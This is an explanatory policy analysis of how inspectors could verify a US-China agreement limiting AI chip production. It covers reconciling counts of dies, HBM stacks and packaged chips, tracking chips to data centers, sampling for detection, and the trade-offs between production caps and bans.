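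The safety channel is for incidents. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how officials had proposed, in the talks beforehand, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. None of this is verification, because a state can send such a notice without letting anyone check its facilities, but it does give officials who might later negotiate inspections a reason to keep talking.

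Researchers have gone further than their governments. In November 2026, Chinese and Western specialists jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They discuss how to turn AI governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and distinguish three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Counting chips would presumably fall under infrastructure. They warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research, testing and work with the authorities in both countries. They also suggest research on verification tools that both sides would trust, and this research could start before any agreement on limits.

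### What China would get in return

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to give up that threat in exchange for limits on both countries.

The significance of China's domestic chip production depends on the form of the agreement's limit. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio of US to Chinese computing power between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The table starts from a ratio of 10 to 1 and does not account for retired chips.

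| Rule | US and Chinese stocks after five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips on either side | 10 and 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Each side adds 20% of its starting stock a year | 20 and 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Each side adds one unit a year | 15 and 6 | 2.5 to 1 |

A freeze would preserve the American lead, which Salib and Goldstein think China would refuse. Equal production would eliminate most of that lead within five years, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that. A bargain would probably fall between the two, with a shared ceiling that China could eventually reach.

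American opinion is divided over whether a threat would work. Rhodium Group describes one camp, which includes Anthropic, as believing that the United States can afford to slow down only if China slows down too, which makes strict controls a condition for pacing. The other camp thinks tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under each policy:

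| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chips | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sales and supervised cloud access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement, the 2030 figure depends mostly on how many chips China makes, so the threat is much weaker if Chinese production grows quickly. Neither side can be sure how quickly it will grow. Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports. Washington could learn whether Huawei or Bessent was right by monitoring Chinese production, and Beijing may see an advantage in withholding that information.

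Offering China more American chips may not do much to persuade it to accept an agreement. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it is allowed to buy with a license. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He thinks China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was a negotiating tactic, but China may simply not have wanted to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

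Beijing has shown more interest in memory. RANE (2025) reports that Beijing insisted on including HBM in any trade deal, and that it pressed the United States in June 2025 to lift controls on chip-design software. An agreement could allow sales of HBM to China on condition that every stack went to a monitored packaging plant. Inspectors could then use the sellers' records to work out how many chips to expect, since a million stacks would be enough for 125,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 95,000 H100-equivalents. If the sales began before inspectors had counted China's spare dies, Huawei could make an unknown number of chips from them.

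The United States could offer other inducements that require it to give up less. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe applications of AI with states that join, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. China would value this less than most countries would because it already has strong AI companies. It would value information about American production more, but the United States can't provide much of that information alone.

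### Plants in Taiwan and South Korea

Most AI chips for American companies come from plants outside the United States. Under a treaty between only the United States and China, American inspectors could visit SMIC in Shanghai, but Chinese inspectors in the United States could visit only one TSMC fab phase, Intel's plants and the data centers. In McGuire's high case, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 have about 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. At those rates, Huawei would need 16 days to make a significant quantity, and Nvidia would need about 15 hours.

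The United States could cover part of the gap by requiring Nvidia and other American designers to report every chip they order from TSMC. But China would have to take those reports on trust and would probably want someone to count the chips at TSMC's plants, which would need a special arrangement in Taiwan. Beijing and Taipei might both accept inspectors from neutral countries working under a contract with TSMC and the Taiwanese authorities.

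Taiwan already coordinates with the United States on chips, and their trade agreement calls for "alignment" on export controls. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART’s Export Control Puzzle*, asks what that alignment requires. Closer alignment makes China more likely to regard TSMC's records as American.

South Korea might be easier to persuade. Samsung and SK hynix lost a large market for HBM in China when the United States restricted exports, and they would regain some of it under an agreement that allowed monitored sales. Both companies also run memory plants in China, so they would deal with inspectors there in any case. In return, South Korea would have to let inspectors count HBM stacks at Icheon, Cheongju and Cheonan, including stacks bound for American chips.

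If Taiwan refused, China could try to count American chips as they arrived at data centers. But it would miss any that American companies installed in other countries, and it would have no production total to check its count against.

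## Combining counts from several stages

A wafer count can give a badly wrong chip total if the fab lies about its yield, and a packaging count misses chips packaged at a hidden plant. Inspectors could catch some of this cheating by comparing counts from different stages, since a false figure from one plant shouldn't match true figures from another.

### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of nearly the whole supply chain, from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until each new chip was in a declared facility. The draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate this monitoring. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the inspectorate declared that acceptable monitoring was in place.

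The inspectorate would normally approve sales of AI chips between member states and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built a supply chain and then left the agreement could make chips for many years.

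The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not to stockpile chips for a breakout.

The article leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip production facility to a future annex, so it doesn't specify which counts inspectors would compare or how large a discrepancy would lead them to act. Factories get even less attention in other proposals. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include fab inspections and only two include production caps.

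### Reconciling dies with memory

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers in a month, each with room for 63 H100-sized dies. It declares a yield of 60 percent, but the true yield is 65 percent. Each working die goes into a chip with six HBM stacks, like Nvidia's H200.

| | Declared | True | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 630,000 | 630,000 | 0 |
| Working dies | 378,000 | 409,500 | 31,500 |
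| HBM stacks needed to use them all | 2,268,000 | 2,457,000 | 189,000 |

The owner now has 31,500 working dies that the inspectors think are scrap. Two months of these extra dies would be enough for 63,000 H100-equivalents, more than the significant quantity of 55,000 in the earlier example of a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. But a hidden packaging plant would need 189,000 HBM stacks to use one month's extra dies.

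A memory count could reveal that those stacks were missing. Inspectors would compare the number of stacks that left the memory plants with the number in finished chips, in storage and in destroyed rejects, much as nuclear inspectors do with a material balance. Packaging losses couldn't explain the gap, because at a 98 percent yield, packaging the declared chips would ruin only about 45,000 stacks.

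But the two counts have to cover the same period. In this example, the packaging plants use about 82,000 stacks a day, so the 189,000 stolen stacks are little more than two days' supply. If the memory makers ended their monthly count on the 30th and the packagers ended theirs on the 28th, the difference in dates alone could create a gap about as large as the theft. Inspectors could avoid this by matching the serial numbers of individual stacks instead of comparing monthly totals.

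The cheat might get the missing stacks from a memory maker that also lied about its yield. By the earlier estimate, 189,000 stacks are less than 2 percent of monthly world production. For chips made by TSMC with memory from SK hynix, two companies under different governments would have to conspire. In China, Huawei controls companies that make both logic and memory, so agreement between their books would be much weaker evidence.

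A stockpile would defeat the comparison without any conspiracy. If the cheat had bought 189,000 stacks before the agreement began, every new stack would still be in its recorded location. The old stacks would fill about 19 liters, roughly the volume of a small suitcase. Inspectors could learn of them only from an opening inventory, old sales records or a search.

The memory count is also useless if the chip needs no HBM. The cheat couldn't use the 31,500 spare dies with graphics memory, because a die's memory connections are part of its circuit design. It would need a different design and a different set of masks, which a register of mask designs at the fab could reveal.

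A simpler way to deal with the false yield is for inspectors to count the rejected dies and watch their destruction. A fab that declares a 60 percent yield has to account for 252,000 rejects, but only 220,500 of its dies are defective, so it would have to hand over 31,500 good dies to make up the number. The memory count is a second check in case the fab fools those inspectors, for example by substituting dummy dies.

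### When the counts disagree

A gap of 189,000 stacks would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a series of increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would start by asking for an explanation, then investigate the site more intensively. If the findings were still ambiguous, they could ask for access that the agreement wouldn't normally allow, demand a temporary pause, or apply a partial penalty.

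To explain the gap, the inspectors might first ask whether a shipment was in transit, then recount the stacks in storage at both plants. If the gap remains, they could compare the fab's electrical test records with its declared yield. It makes sense to leave this step until after the recount because opening the test records would expose trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues have pauses at data centers in mind, but a pause at a packaging plant would also make sense. It would keep the gap from growing while inspectors looked for the missing stacks, though a hidden plant could still use the ones it already had.

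### From package to server

Inspectors have to track a finished chip until it is in a monitored data center. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each chip when it is made, then recording its owners, transfers and declared use in a central, tamper-resistant database. It warns that such a system could become merely symbolic without routine and credible checks. It also notes that AI chips are hard to track because companies make millions of them a year and they are easy to carry.

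The records would begin at the packaging plant, where inspectors could close each crate with a numbered seal. Other inspectors at the server factory would check the seal, open the crate and record which chip went into which server. If the seal was intact, they wouldn't have to recount the chips. If each crate held 100 chips, a year's output of 5 million chips would need 50,000 seals. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to a statement that Scher and colleagues quote.

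Servers often pass through several more companies before they reach a data center. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that sell to a wide network of small resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow every chip through this network under current export controls, partly because US officials would need foreign governments' cooperation to see the resellers' records. A treaty could require that cooperation. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require at least 14 days' notice of any transfer and the inspectorate's approval before it went ahead.

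Somebody also has to be responsible when a chip disappears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible, which would give every company a reason to check its customers. This is much stricter than current US law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips.

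Paper records and labels are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Inspectors should therefore check people's credentials, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works.

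Failed and retired chips need the same care. If an illustrative 5 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents failed each year, that would be about 18 significant quantities. An owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends supervised disposal, as for chemical or nuclear materials. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require officials to certify the destruction. It would also forbid owners to salvage parts without permission, since some parts of a failed chip may still work.

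### Checking a random sample

Suppose the packaging plants ship 5 million B200-type chips in a year. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, about 24,000 of them make up a significant quantity. If *M* of the *N* chips are missing and the thief has left dummies that fool an inspector with probability *d*, the earlier formula for a random sample of *n* chips becomes:

$$\text{chance of missing the theft} \approx \left(1-\frac{M(1-d)}{N}\right)^n$$

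| Dummies that fool inspectors | Chips to examine for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| Half | 960 |
| Nine in ten | 4,800 |

Examining each chip more carefully therefore helps as much as examining more chips. An inspector who only reads labels might have to see ten times as many chips to get the same result as one who tests whether each chip works.

The 480 chips could be in hundreds of buildings, so visiting them all would take a lot of travel. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. They rate this method as highly effective but note that it is untried in export control. A laboratory could then test the chips thoroughly. Owners would lose the use of only about one chip in 10,000, but the notice would have to be too short for a thief to retrieve a stolen chip.

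### The easiest way around

Baker and colleagues break verification into tasks that all have to succeed, such as confirming what declared data centers do and making sure nobody has a hidden one. They argue that the system is about as strong as its weakest task, because a rational cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect.

The same reasoning applies within the supply chain. Baker distinguishes several ways to obtain unmonitored chips, including underreporting a fab's output, building a secret fab and stealing finished chips. The table uses a similar breakdown to show which counts could detect each kind of cheating.

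| How the cheat gets chips | Die count at fab | Stack count at memory plant | Chip count at packaging plant | Tracking to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides extra dies and packages them secretly with new HBM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves chips out of a declared packaging plant's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes chips without HBM at an ordinary packaging plant | Yes, with a mask register | No | No | No |
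| Steals chips on the way to a data center | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps chips made before the agreement | No | No | No | No |

Two checks on the same kind of cheating reinforce each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give an example in which a cheat has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is:

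$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

If those are the chances of getting extra dies past the fab count and the memory count, hiding extra dies works only 1 percent of the time. But if keeping old chips in an undeclared warehouse works 60 percent of the time, the cheat will do that instead. Adding a third check on new dies might cut the 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the cheat's best chance would still be 60 percent. The inspectorate would do better to spend the money looking for old chips.

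The checks also have to be independent. If the same company keeps both sets of books, or the same official can be bribed at both plants, the chance of evading both could be as high as 5 percent.

A real cheat may not choose the weakest point, because it doesn't know where that is or because another method is cheaper. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of publishing some details of the verification methods so that outsiders can test them, while keeping other details secret.

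A cheat could combine small violations at several stages, but this gains nothing as long as inspectors investigate every missing chip. Suppose random checks at each of three stages have a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft of a whole significant quantity. A thief who takes a third of that quantity from each stage has about a 46 percent chance of escaping detection at each stage, but only a 10 percent chance of escaping at all three, the same as if he had taken it all from one stage.

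Splitting a theft across several stages does help the thief if inspectors excuse small discrepancies. If they attribute any gap of up to 20,000 chips to measurement error, a thief could take 18,300 H100-type chips at each of three stages and collect a significant quantity without triggering an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each task than for the agreement as a whole. Inspectors should also add up the unexplained gaps from every stage, but they can do this only if the teams at different plants share their figures.

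### Two stages or the whole chain

Each added stage means more sites and possibly more governments that have to consent. The table gives the number of main sites outside China described in earlier sections.

| What inspectors monitor | Main sites outside China | Consent needed besides the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | About 12 | Taiwan and South Korea, later Malaysia |
| Packaging and HBM stacking | About 15 | The same, plus Singapore from 2027 |
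| Packaging, HBM stacking and leading-edge logic | About 23 | The same, plus Japan from 2028 |
| Everything up to the data center | Thousands | Every state with AI server factories or data centers |

Monitoring HBM stacking as well as packaging adds little to the count because both happen in mostly the same places. Adding the fabs brings in more sites but few new governments. Data centers increase the count much more, but an agreement that limits the total stock of chips or their use has to monitor them.

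Cost is unlikely to determine how many factories to monitor. Keeping 30 resident monitors at each of the 23 sites would cost $345 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person. That is enough to buy about 11,000 H100s at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues. There is also precedent for permanent inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

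Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Harack and colleagues point out that a combination of checks can threaten a state's security more than any single check would. For example, a wafer count and a count of good dies together reveal a fab's yield. Inspectors could keep the yield secret by counting only the dies that leave the fab, but then they couldn't check that number against wafer starts.

Cryptographic escrow could help. Harack and colleagues describe it as a way for a state to commit to information now and reveal it later. A fab could give inspectors a short code calculated from each day's production log. The code wouldn't reveal the log, but if inspectors later had reason to ask for it, they could recalculate the code to check that nobody had changed the log. A fab could still falsify a log when writing it, so inspectors would have to open a few logs at random.

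Starting with a few stages would save time. Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of even one stage can make later ones easier to govern, and that an agreement could begin with the most advanced chips and expand from there. As in the earlier plan for China, inspectors could start at the gates of packaging and HBM plants, since states could probably agree on that sooner than on access to fab logs. Speed matters because the world makes enough HBM for about 1.4 million chips a month. If those were all B200s, each month of delay would add more than 3 million H100-equivalents to the stock that inspectors would have to trace.

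How much an agreement can leave unmonitored depends on its purpose. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware, and say that leaving out the other 20 percent may or may not be politically acceptable. Covering 80 percent might be enough for an agreement that aims only to slow the growth of computing power. It would be far too little for a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, since 20 percent of a year's chips would be more than 60 significant quantities.

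### Production caps and halts

A production cap should be set in H100-equivalents, because chips get faster with every new model. If chips last five years, replacing the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2026 would take about 4 million a year. Even at that rate, the world would produce a significant quantity every five days, so a cap doesn't remove the need to track each chip.

A cap also leaves the factories in place. It directly limits only output, although Scher and colleagues want it to prevent a buildup of excess production capacity. A state could keep packaging lines idle, or use leading-edge fabs to make phone chips, and switch them to AI chips after leaving the agreement. The draft's controls on equipment sales would slow the construction of new lines but wouldn't affect existing ones.

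Scher and colleagues suggest banning all new AI chips as a fallback if states can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. The world would then lose the large benefits of new chips for medicine, science and other permitted uses.

A ban would be easier to verify than a cap. An inspector who finds an AI chip leaving a plant under a cap has to work out whether it is within the quota and where it is going, whereas under a ban any such chip is a violation. HBM plants would be especially easy to check, because nobody would have a permitted reason to make large numbers of stacks for AI chips. Logic fabs would still need inspectors to check that they made only phone processors and other permitted chips.

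A ban would leave existing chips in use and make them more valuable as they became scarcer. This would give thieves more reason to steal them and owners more reason to hide them. The inspectorate could move staff from the factories to data centers, where it would need most of them.

The draft's voting rules make it much easier to halt production at one plant than to cap production worldwide. A cap needs both the United States and China to agree. But either country can veto the inspectorate's decisions, so either could apparently keep a plant closed by refusing to accept its monitoring as adequate. China could use this power against TSMC, and the United States could use it against SMIC. Taiwan and South Korea, which would lose the most from a halt, would initially have no vote. They would have good reason to insist on written standards for acceptable monitoring and a deadline for deciding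 whether a plant had met them.
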